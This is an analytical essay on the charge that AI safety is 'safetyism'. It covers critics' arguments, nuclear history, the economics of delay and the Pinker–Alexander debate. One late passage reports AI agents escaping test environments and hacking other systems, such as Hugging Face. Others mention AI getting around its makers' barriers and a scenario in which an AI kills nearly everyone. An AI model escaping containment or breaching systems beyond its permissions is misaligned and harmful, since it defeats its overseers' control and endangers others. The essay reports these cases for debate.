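# Is AI safety a case of "safetyism"?

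## What "safetyism" means and who applies the word to AI

Safetyism is a pejorative name for a culture that treats safety as a sacred value, one that people refuse to trade off against anything else. Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech lawyer, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, popularized the word in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), a book about American universities. Since 2023, several technology investors and writers have applied it to people who worry about artificial intelligence, and officials in Washington later made much the same complaint.

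AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Its advocates worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and about superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Many of them regard such systems as an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Critics often tie this worry to the precautionary principle. The mild form of the principle holds that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. Strong versions require developers to show that a new technology is safe before anyone uses it. The opposite default, permissionless innovation, lets people try new things until someone shows that they cause harm.

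### The concept in Lukianoff and Haidt

The acknowledgements in *The Coddling* credit the word to Pamela Paresky, who was Lukianoff's chief research officer at the free-speech group FIRE while he and Haidt were writing. The book calls a culture safetyist when it treats safety as a sacred value, which psychologists define as something people refuse to trade for other things. Most parents do make such trades. They care a great deal about their children's safety and still accept the risk of driving them to the beach. The book adds that "safety" on campus had come to include emotional safety, so a lecture could count as a danger.

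Lukianoff and Haidt trace this culture to three false beliefs: that hardship makes people weaker, that people should always trust their feelings, and that life is a battle between good and evil people. The second belief matters most for the later argument about AI. Therapists call this habit of trusting feelings emotional reasoning ("I feel threatened, so there is a threat") and class it as a cognitive distortion, an error in thinking associated with anxiety and depression.

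The book bases its argument that overprotection does damage on antifragility, Nassim Taleb's term for the way some things, such as muscles, grow stronger under stress and weaker without it. Quillette's *Is Safetyism Destroying a Generation?*, a favourable review from 2018, retells the argument using a trial of 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy. By the age of five, 17 per cent of the children whose parents kept them away from peanuts had the allergy, compared with 3 per cent of those who ate a peanut snack.

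Much of what the book said about students was anecdotal, and Jared Celniker, Megan Ringel, Karli Nelson and Peter Ditto made the first attempt to measure it in 2022. Sanchez (2022), in *Cognitive distortions linked to safetyism beliefs, support for trigger warnings*, reports that the researchers surveyed 786 people from the student subject pool of the University of California, Irvine, mostly women, who took part online for course credit. They asked how often the students experienced ten common cognitive distortions and how far they agreed with safetyist statements, for instance that emotional pain is dangerous or that speech can be violence. Students who reported more distortions agreed more with these statements, as did those who avoided conflict or held socially or economically liberal views. More resilient and more analytical students agreed less. The link with distortions remained after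 the researchers controlled for resilience, analytic thinking and other traits. However, they had devised the safetyism measure for this study and warned that their data could not show what causes what. Distorted thinking might accompany extreme beliefs of any kind.

A later survey gives a better idea of how strong such links are. *The words can harm scale* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2026) measured a related belief, that speech can do lasting psychological harm, in 956 American adults who roughly mirrored the country in age, gender and race. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The belief correlated with support for top-down censorship at r = 0.52 (about 27 per cent of the variation), with liberal politics at 0.29 (8 per cent) and with youth at 0.10 (1 per cent). People who held the belief reported more anxiety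 and depression. They also rated themselves as more empathic and slightly more humble about their own opinions, which does not fit the caricature of the campus zealot. The average score was 60 on a scale where 50 means neither agreement nor disagreement, so the belief is not confined to a fringe.

It is much less clear whether safetyist practices do the damage that the book alleges. For *Investigating Intellectual Safetyism*, an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, Pratt (2023) followed 107 first-year students for four weeks. The students reported each week how often they met trigger warnings, safe spaces and similar practices, and they faced a public-speaking task at the start and the end. Exposure made no difference to how resilient they thought they were, their attitude to stress or their anxiety before the speech, but the more exposed students saw the speech as more demanding. Because the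 study was small and short, it is only weak evidence against the coddling thesis.

Other critics reject the concept itself. John Warner titled a column for Inside Higher Ed "Safetyism Was Never Real". Moira Weigel, reviewing the book for The Guardian in 2018, objected that Lukianoff and Haidt treat the crises that motivate young people as if they were all in their heads, when many of those people run a measurably higher risk of poverty, rape or being killed by the police. Her objection also applies well beyond the campus, because calling a worry safetyism assumes that the danger is small, and people usually disagree about how large it is.

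### From campuses to AI

Hobart and Huber (2023) made the borrowing explicit in "Against Safetyism", an essay that the technology newsletter Pirate Wires published on 17 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Byrne Hobart writes a newsletter about finance and technology, and Tobias Huber is a writer and company founder. In their opening argument, which RealClearBooks excerpted, they write that stories of AI doomsday rest on "questionable, and often highly anthropomorphizing assumptions": that nobody can build safety measures into these systems or contain them, that natural selection will act on a future AGI, and that a superintelligent AI will invariably turn evil. This is a loose description of the other side. AI safety researchers try to build safety measures into these systems, and their usual worry is that a capable system will pursue the wrong goal, which it could do without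 malice.

Mike Solana, who edits Pirate Wires, was more ambivalent in his introduction to the essay. He granted that AI might be dangerous, which the essay disputes in its opening paragraphs. He said he was no "blind accelerationist", called the technology's potential fundamentally unpredictable and thought concern about it generally justified. But he dismissed complaints about racist chatbots and talk of firebombing data centres, and he suggested that the philosophy of safetyism was "perhaps, more dangerous than any of the field's most existential concerns".

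Hobart and Huber broadened the charge in their book *Boom* (2024), using a word that had described a state of mind among students to describe a whole civilisation. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, they say that "AI safetyism" has come to dominate Silicon Valley, and that the obsession with aligning AI to human wishes could, by slowing progress, "become an existential risk in itself". They treat AI safetyism and hostility to nuclear energy, fracking and space exploration as symptoms of one ideology.

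Andreessen (2023) makes the most widely read version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, without using the word "safetyism". He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He claims that society has endured "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades" under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", "Precautionary Principle", "sustainability" and "de-growth". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also says the people who hold those ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a mix of resentment, bitterness and rage that gives them mistaken values. This is close to the psychology of *The Coddling of the American Mind*, with resentment in place of fragility. He goes further than Hobart and Huber on AI, writing that any deceleration will lead to deaths, and that those AI would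 have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder".

In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend that line. Andreessen cited the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen, arguing that people notice the harm a technology does but overlook the good they lose by not having it. He added that computing had enjoyed "a free pass" for half a century because microchips don't frighten people the way dams and reactors do, but that the hysteria that once met atomic power had now reached software. His complaint was about elites, and he thought the public likes technology well enough.

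Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a chip company. Verdon helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that took shape in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. According to its founding texts, which borrow from thermodynamics, life, markets and technology are one long process that captures energy and uses it to build ever more complex structures, and attempts to steer or slow that process will fail or do harm. Supporters call anyone who wants to slow it a "decel". Some early texts also profess no particular loyalty to biological intelligence. A reader who accepts that position might not see the replacement of people by machines as a loss, so no evidence about risk could settle their disagreement with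 AI safety.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, approaches the subject through the stagnation thesis, the claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. His venture firm joked in 2011 that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, then the maximum length of a tweet. Thiel blames regulation and a loss of nerve, which he attributes partly to the fear of nuclear war. Andreessen shares the thesis and told Pethokoukis that American productivity grew about twice as fast before the late 1960s as it has since.

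In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, Thiel gave the thesis a religious form. He argued that in the modern world the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would come to power by talking constantly of catastrophe from climate change, nuclear weapons or AI, and by offering peace and safety under a single world government. According to press accounts of leaked recordings, he named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, as the kind of figure he meant. Thiel fears the government that people might accept to escape these dangers, and he does not say the dangers are imaginary.

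### What the critics are claiming

These writers share an opponent, and it is easy to take them for a single school. They disagree with AI safety about different quantities, though, and a little notation helps to keep these apart. Suppose that some act of caution, say a two-year pause in training larger models, would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by an amount r, and that the catastrophe would cost L. The pause has a price C in delayed medicines and lost growth. It also brings some probability q of a new disaster of size M, such as a tyranny run by the body that enforces the pause. Then the pause is worth having if

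r × L > C + q × M.

Hobart and Huber dispute r in their essay. If the stories of doom rest on bad assumptions, there is almost no danger for caution to reduce, and the fear is a mistake. The unseen deaths Andreessen describes belong to C, the cost of caution, as does the inhibited progress described in *Boom*. Thiel's argument about world government concerns q and M, because he claims that the remedy is worse than the risk.

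Haldar makes Thiel's point without the theology in *AI doomers will doom us*, a post on a personal blog. He argues that to enforce a halt, a government would have to monitor every semiconductor factory, search for hidden ones, and watch for large draws of electricity that might indicate a secret training run. He also argues that a body with such powers would go on to find other technologies to stop. The argument is much stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against, for instance, a duty to test models before release, which needs no such monitoring.

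The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each claim. Research on how AI systems behave can show whether the fear is mistaken. Judging what is lost through caution requires evidence from economics and history. Whether emergency powers over computing would ever lapse is a political question that reassuring research results would not settle. The claims also do not support one another very well. Thiel's argument does not require the fear to be false, because a would-be world government could make even better use of a justified fear.

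All of this differs somewhat from the fault that Lukianoff and Haidt described. A safetyist in their sense declines to do the calculation and treats any r above zero as decisive, whatever is on the right-hand side. Someone who does the calculation and comes out in favour of a pause is not a safetyist, even if every number they used is badly wrong.

Critics have their best case for the word "safetyism" when an advocate argues from minute probabilities. Some philosophers count in L all the generations that extinction would prevent, which makes L so large that reducing the risk by one in a billion outweighs any sacrifice a society could make. Preventing extinction then works just like a sacred value, because nothing can be traded against it. An advocate who puts the danger at ten per cent within a few decades doesn't need to count future generations, because ten per cent of the people now alive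 is already some 800 million expected deaths.

### Changes in meaning

Lukianoff and Haidt objected that campuses had stretched the word "safety", which used to mean protection from bodily harm, to cover distress. The people whom Hobart and Huber attack use the word in the old sense. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* quotes the sentence that leading AI researchers and executives signed in 2023 at the invitation of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even if one finds that sentence absurd, it is about people dying, and the original case against safetyism was that hurt feelings are different from physical harm.

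The remedy for safetyism also applies only partly to AI. Antifragility is a reason to expose children to some risk, such as climbing a tree, because a child can learn from a fall if she survives it. The same reasoning works well for small AI failures, from which companies and regulators can learn, and it supports releasing systems step by step instead of withholding them until they are perfect. It doesn't help where the first failure would be irrecoverable. The two sides disagree about whether AI could fail that way, and calling a concern "safetyism" doesn't resolve the disagreement.

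The AI industry also causes confusion by using "safety" for two activities with little in common. The first is controlling what chatbots say. Companies train their models to refuse slurs, sexual material or medical advice, and employ "trust and safety" teams to write the rules. The second is trying to keep people in control of systems that may become more capable than they are. Readers of *The Coddling of the American Mind* can fairly criticise a chatbot that lectures its user over an off-colour joke, since the rule behind the lecture may well treat words as injuries. But the lecture has no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers. Andreessen lists "trust and safety" and "existential risk" as names for the same campaign. Solana separates them, scorning the fuss about offensive chatbots but taking the risk of losing control seriously. The distinction sometimes blurs,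 since a rule that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen is a content rule meant to save lives.

Much of the public anger at "AI safety" is about content rules, but the people who receive it have often shown little interest in those rules.

### Tests for the charge

Stripped of these confusions, the accusation comes down to three questions that evidence can answer.

Whether AI safety advocates fit the definition of safetyism depends mainly on whether they refuse trade-offs. An advocate who can say what evidence, safeguards or benefits would persuade her to go ahead treats safety as one value among others, even if her conditions are strict. One who would give up any benefit to avoid any risk fits the definition. Critics of AI safety can ignore trade-offs too. When Andreessen calls the deaths that follow from any deceleration a form of murder, he leaves out the risks of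 going ahead. Sorting everyone into two camps is also too simple. A commenter at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, calls the choice between safetyism and anti-safetyism a "false dichotomy" and points out that much of the work on nuclear safety was very good.

*Do feelings take the place of evidence?* This question concerns emotional reasoning, which Andreessen also alleges with the phrase "emotional hysteria." The tone of the warnings is poor evidence either way, since people also sound frightened when they have good reason to be. Better tests are whether advocates offer arguments that others can check, run experiments that might prove them wrong, and revise their estimates when the results come in. Taken alone, the 2023 sentence does badly by this standard because it asserts a priority without giving reasons. Any good reasons have to come from the research behind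 it.

The charge of safetyism against AI safety requires that people who worry about AI also be cautious about technology in general, although Lukianoff and Haidt's definition does not. If worry about AI is one symptom of a culture that has been holding back progress since about 1970, the people who worry should also be wary of reactors, gene editing and rockets. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that anyone's opinion of nuclear power reveals "basically" all of their other political views. That claim can be tested by looking up what people who want to slow AI down think of nuclear power.

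## What nuclear power, past panics and the cost of delay show

Critics who call AI safety "safetyism" base the charge on history. They argue that people have repeatedly feared new technologies too much, and that the fear has done more harm than the technologies. Their favourite example is nuclear power. In his manifesto, Andreessen recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American reactors by 2000. He says that opponents invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, and calls the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".

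### Nuclear power

He is right that reactors are safe. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes 24.6 deaths and nuclear power about 0.03. The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where most died from the strain of evacuation, not radiation. Some estimates for Chernobyl are far higher, but even a toll of 60,000 would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.64, a thirty-eighth of coal's. The coal figure is probably too low, because it comes from European plants with good pollution controls and from older research on air pollution.

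Closing reactors can therefore kill people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors almost at once and set dates for closing the rest. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha modelled how the country's power stations would have run without the phase-out. They found that coal had replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

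Rising construction costs did much to stop the building of reactors in the United States, but it is harder to say how far safety rules were to blame. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country doubled its nuclear capacity. For one standard reactor design, 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a government cost database of the time, much of this was due to safety regulation, as rules multiplied, designers changed plans halfway through, crews redid finished work and managers worried about inspectors. But the 72 per cent also includes the cost of ordinary bad management, so it does not measure the effect of safety rules alone. The cost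 of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the researchers found that safety rules explain only part of that rise. On recent projects, labour productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

Nuclear plant costs were also rising before the best-known rules existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an early report that found an increase of 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968. Changing safety requirements contributed, but so did wages, materials and interest, some of which also made coal and oil plants more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* instead blames regulation. It also notes the oddity that, on the American left, supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation raised its cost much, while opponents insist that it did.

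Andreessen's account of the precautionary principle is wrong. The principle grew out of the German idea of *Vorsorge*, or foresight, which West German officials wrote into their environmental programme of 1971 and an air-pollution law of 1974. In the 1980s the government feared for the country's forests and used the principle to justify strict limits on smoke from large power stations, many of them coal-fired. Governments then applied it to pollution in the North Sea and, in 1992, included it in the Rio Declaration on the environment.

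The closest support for his version is an older law, West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which required reactor operators to take precautions against damage. But one of the act's stated aims was to promote nuclear power. In 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the act in a case about a new type of reactor at Kalkar, and ruled that citizens had to live with whatever small risk remained after proper precautions. By then American orders for reactors had already collapsed, and few English speakers had heard of a precautionary principle. Opponents of nuclear power did invoke the principle later, so his claim about its effects is stronger than his claim about its origin.

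Some caution about reactors was also worthwhile. The commenter at Roots of Progress who praised nuclear safety work credits containment units and other safety engineering in part for the lack of casualties at Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The Chernobyl reactor had no full containment building. The same commenter blames the industry's troubles on a review and approval system that gave regulators no incentive to weigh costs against benefits, and wants AI to have safety engineering without that kind of agency. Supporters of nuclear power have a selfish reason to want safety engineering too, because accidents lead to phase-outs. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and the German phase-out, whose deaths Jarvis and his colleagues counted, followed an accident in Japan.

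The comparison with AI is weakest on the size of the worst case. Chernobyl was about as bad as a reactor accident gets, yet the other reactors on the site resumed operating, and the last ran until 2000. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They wrote their paper, *The Problem*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

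Others doubt that an AI could do so much damage. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, points out that biological weapons are hard to make, that launching nuclear missiles takes several people, and that most large companies and banks keep backups disconnected from any network. These are good reasons to doubt particular catastrophe scenarios, but they are less reassuring about a system that could look for routes its makers had not thought of, or persuade people to help it. If AI failures are as local as reactor failures, however, the nuclear precedent applies almost fully, and heavy regulation could cause many more deaths than it prevents.

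### The price of a year's delay

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder applies the same lesson to medicine that has not been invented yet. Some arithmetic helps to test it, though the numbers here are an illustration and not a forecast. About 60 million people die each year, and 8.2 billion are alive. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. Since extinction would cost 8.2 billion, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

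30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.37 percentage points.

To justify a year's delay, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent would have to believe that the extra year of safety work removes about a twenty-seventh of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject the delay even if it removed the danger entirely. Andreessen is right that delay could do terrible harm, but he is wrong to think this settles the matter.

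The sum assumes that a year's delay reduces the risk, which depends on what people do in that year. If safety researchers make no progress while computer chips keep improving, the delay may only postpone the danger and make the eventual jump in capability more abrupt. If only careful companies stop, the careless ones gain the lead and the risk goes up.

It also counts every death alike, although most people who die in a given year are old. Ordinary medical progress might give each of them another ten years, while extinction would take several decades from the average person. Counting years of life instead of lives would make the required cut in risk smaller. If AI could stop ageing, though, people would lose far more years to delay.

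The calculation also leaves out people not yet born. In a 2003 essay, "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave them full weight, as utilitarians do, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The economist Charles Jones studied the trade between growth and extinction in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his first model AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. People should go on using it as long as

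g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts v at 6. Using AI is worthwhile at first, because 10 per cent is more than 6 per cent, and people should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how much people gain from additional wealth once they are rich. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their welfare, v rises slowly, and they should use AI for 40 years. By then they would be about 55 times richer and would have accepted roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income fades faster, another common assumption in economics, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. But if AI also halved the death rate, even people with these more cautious preferences would accept a one-off extinction risk of around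 a quarter. Jones treats the level of risk as given, so his model cannot be used to estimate how much a delay would reduce it.

Bostrom took up that question in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), this time counting only people who are already alive. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He estimates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone at the death rate of a healthy young adult. Developing it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. This assumes that the only alternative is never to build it. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best course in many versions of his model is to move fast until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full use. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

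His conclusions are close to Andreessen's on the value of speed, but they allow for a pause, which would be wrong by Andreessen's slogan. His conclusions also depend on ignoring future generations and on expecting AI to defeat ageing. Many people would reject one or both assumptions, and the permissible risk falls steeply without them.

### False alarms and motives

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Andreessen argued against the fear of AI in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He predicted a patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist. He called the alarm about AI a moral panic, a wave of fear out of proportion to its cause, like earlier panics over electric light, cars and radio. He granted that a panic can grow around a legitimate concern, and he took the criminal use of AI seriously, though he thought existing laws and defensive AI could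 deal with it. But he called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", because a machine has no wants and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complained that believers in the danger offered no testable hypothesis.

He then turned to motives, using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". When American states restricted the sale of alcohol, Baptists supported the laws on principle and bootleggers profited from them. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would gain if regulation shut out smaller competitors, as well as people whose salaries depend on the fear. Versions of this argument remain popular. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

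Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives good evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the fear did not start as marketing. He links to a 62-page discussion of AI risk from October 2013 that included Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, before he had worked in technology. He also lists people who left AI companies and gave up large sums to warn about the dangers. This evidence doesn't fully rule out bootleggers, since a sincere executive may still welcome a rule that hurts competitors. But the argument from motives applies equally to Andreessen, whose firm profits if AI companies face few rules, and it can't establish how dangerous the technology is.

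The record of past warnings is better evidence. Sharp, who writes about technology, recalls that Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI thought in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. The model now looks harmless. The main worry was that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Being wrong about that should make a forecaster somewhat less credible, but it does not show that a much more capable system would be easy to control. Sharp also faults Amodei for warning in 2025 that AI could soon bring 20 per cent unemployment, but Amodei said this could take up to five years, so it is too early to judge the warning.

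Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much reassurance a run of false alarms can provide. For someone who starts with no idea how often such warnings come true, it puts the chance that the next one is true at 1/(n + 2) after n false ones. After thirty false alarms, the chance is still about 3 per cent. That is too low to justify confident predictions of doom, but in the illustration above, a year's delay would break even if it removed an eighth of a 3 per cent risk.

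Past alarms are also not a fair sample. People were right to worry about asbestos and leaded petrol, and they acted on warnings about the ozone layer before the worst happened. No surviving society can have a record of correctly predicting its own extinction. The title of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, draws a comparison with a disease that killed millions of people. One can think that governments overreacted to Covid without thinking the danger was imaginary.

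*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) made the point that many mistaken predictions in the past cannot justify dismissing every new worry. Still, people who warn of danger ought to say what would change their minds. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that other members of a forum where much of this worry began reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels much like 2025. Valentine admits that the test is vague, but it does set a date for reconsidering.

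### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted stories of AI doom since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that believers "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, throwing in one dubious assumption after another". A long chain deserves suspicion, since five independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only a one-in-three chance of all holding. But a one-in-three chance of extinction would still be alarming, so Pinker also has to show that the individual steps are implausible.

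In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward point-scoring. He apologized for any offence but still called most of the scenarios preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. His main objection is that people who believe these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

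Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the observation that GPT-6 is more capable than GPT-3 and that later models will be more capable still. He also reviewed Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 the two had argued about models that could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker did not. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Anyone who counts Amodei's false alarms should also count Pinker's mistaken forecasts.

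Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI keeps getting more capable across a wide range of tasks. He does less to answer Pinker's point about experiments. An AI that is better than any person at mathematics may still have to wait weeks for cells to grow in a laboratory, and such delays would give people time to notice trouble and respond.

Pinker (2026) replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has at various times put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes Pinker's dismissal of such figures as "moods with decimal points". The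 jibe is partly fair, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. But anyone who decides to go ahead is also relying on an estimate of the risk, even if they never write it down.

Robbins notices that Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control to it willingly.

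### What the evidence now includes

Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company to promote. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Researchers who can build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects, and they may share the mood of their field. But the survey makes it hard to describe the worry as a fringe belief or an invention of company press offices.

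Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Andreessen asked in 2023 for a testable hypothesis, and safety researchers had long offered one, that a capable system will sometimes get around barriers set by its makers that block its goal. These cases fit that prediction. They also count against the comparison with a toaster, because an agent doesn't have to be alive or want anything in a human sense to break into a computer.

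They are a long way from extinction. Sharp calls the fallout from OpenAI's agents reaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, "exceptionally limited" and complains that safety organisations reported the case too dramatically. He can fairly count the limited damage as evidence for his side, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the damage was limited. If good defences limited it, that is some reassurance about later systems. If the agents weren't capable of doing more, the reassurance will last only until developers build more capable ones.

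## Whether AI safety advocates oppose technology in general

Andreessen's claim about nuclear power is easy to check against the views of the people he criticises, because the best-known of them have written about reactors, drug approval and genetic engineering, in some cases long before anyone called them safetyists.

### What prominent advocates say about other technologies

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, traces his outlook to a book he read at nine, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to the predictions of famine and exhausted resources that were common in the 1960s and 1970s. He grew up believing that scientists and engineers had raised living standards while other people got in their way, including those "scared of nuclear power and trying to regulate it into oblivion". He mocked "solemn-looking bureaucratic committees" and asked whether humanity would have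 done better to hold a public debate before adopting fire. He also cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. A reader objected that the estimate omits the quack remedies nobody tries to sell because the approval process exists. That is a good objection to the estimate, but it doesn't change what Yudkowsky believed. He wrote this 15 years before "Against Safetyism".

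He had even set out to build a superintelligence himself. According to a hostile Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, he expected in the early 2000s that his own institute would finish one "probably around 2008 or 2010". The article's accusation of eugenics also fits poorly with the idea that he fears biotechnology.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the charge in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They support nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the augmentation of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on "a mad invention". They even approve of the coal that London burned to industrialise, although it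 gave bystanders lung cancer, so they do not treat safety as sacred. The page is a reply to critics and probably shows them at their most enthusiastic about technology, but it agrees with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008.

Scott Alexander has complained about medical regulation for years. In *Watch New Health Picks*, on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, he wanted the American drug regulator to accept any medicine that Europe had approved, and predicted "an immediate windfall of dozens of drugs". Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* quotes him on the boards that review medical research on human subjects. He wrote, "If this were a medication, I would not prescribe it," and he estimates that the boards save a handful of people a year and kill at least 10,000 through delay.

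Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and is among the more alarmed commentators, founded a small non-profit called Balsa Research in 2022. It campaigns against the Jones Act, a 1920 law that stops foreign-built ships from carrying goods between American ports, and aims to make housing easier to build.

These are prominent individuals, and their followers may differ from them. There seems to be no published survey of what rationalists (the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing) or effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) think of reactors or gene editing. The closest evidence is an informed impression from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she describes the AI safety people she knows as nerdy early adopters who are enthusiastic about the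 industrial revolution. She adds that they like to think in terms of expected value and long-shot bets with huge payoffs, which is the opposite of refusing all risk.

Their exceptions include a few technologies besides AI. Yudkowsky worried about self-copying nanotechnology and then about engineered plagues. Mowshowitz would restrain gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Many in the field share that concern about biology. Unlike most new technologies, these could all kill people on an enormous scale.

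### "The Dial of Progress"

In June 2023 Mowshowitz tried to explain why people who agreed with him about nearly everything else were, in his view, arguing so badly about AI. He had in mind Andreessen and Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. His essay, "The Dial of Progress", suggests that they think public debate can only turn a single dial, which raises or lowers housing, energy, new drugs and AI together. The best policy might be progress in general with a narrow exception for the danger of extinction, but on this view politics cannot produce such an exception. A call for caution about AI would turn the whole dial down, and the resulting rules would protect established companies without preventing a catastrophe. Anyone who believes this has a reason to attack even good arguments for caution.

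Mowshowitz thinks there is some truth in the theory. During the Covid pandemic, he says, people mostly fought over whether to do more or less, when they should have compared the benefits and drawbacks of each measure. But some people kept insisting on sensible distinctions, such as between indoor and outdoor gatherings, and these gradually gained ground. If he controlled the single dial, he writes, "I would crank that sucker as high as it can go", even though AI might then kill everyone. He believes a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI.

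He also proposed a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign harder for housing, energy and science, and champions of progress would work on those subjects instead of attacking AI safety. He suggested spending as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable.

The theory is hard to prove, and it shares a weakness with Andreessen's talk of *ressentiment*: it attributes what opponents say to a motive they have not admitted. Cowen and Andreessen may simply think the danger is small. Andreessen hasn't consistently championed the dial either. In 2022, two years after he urged Americans to build more, he and his wife objected to plans for multifamily housing in Atherton, the rich Californian town where they lived.

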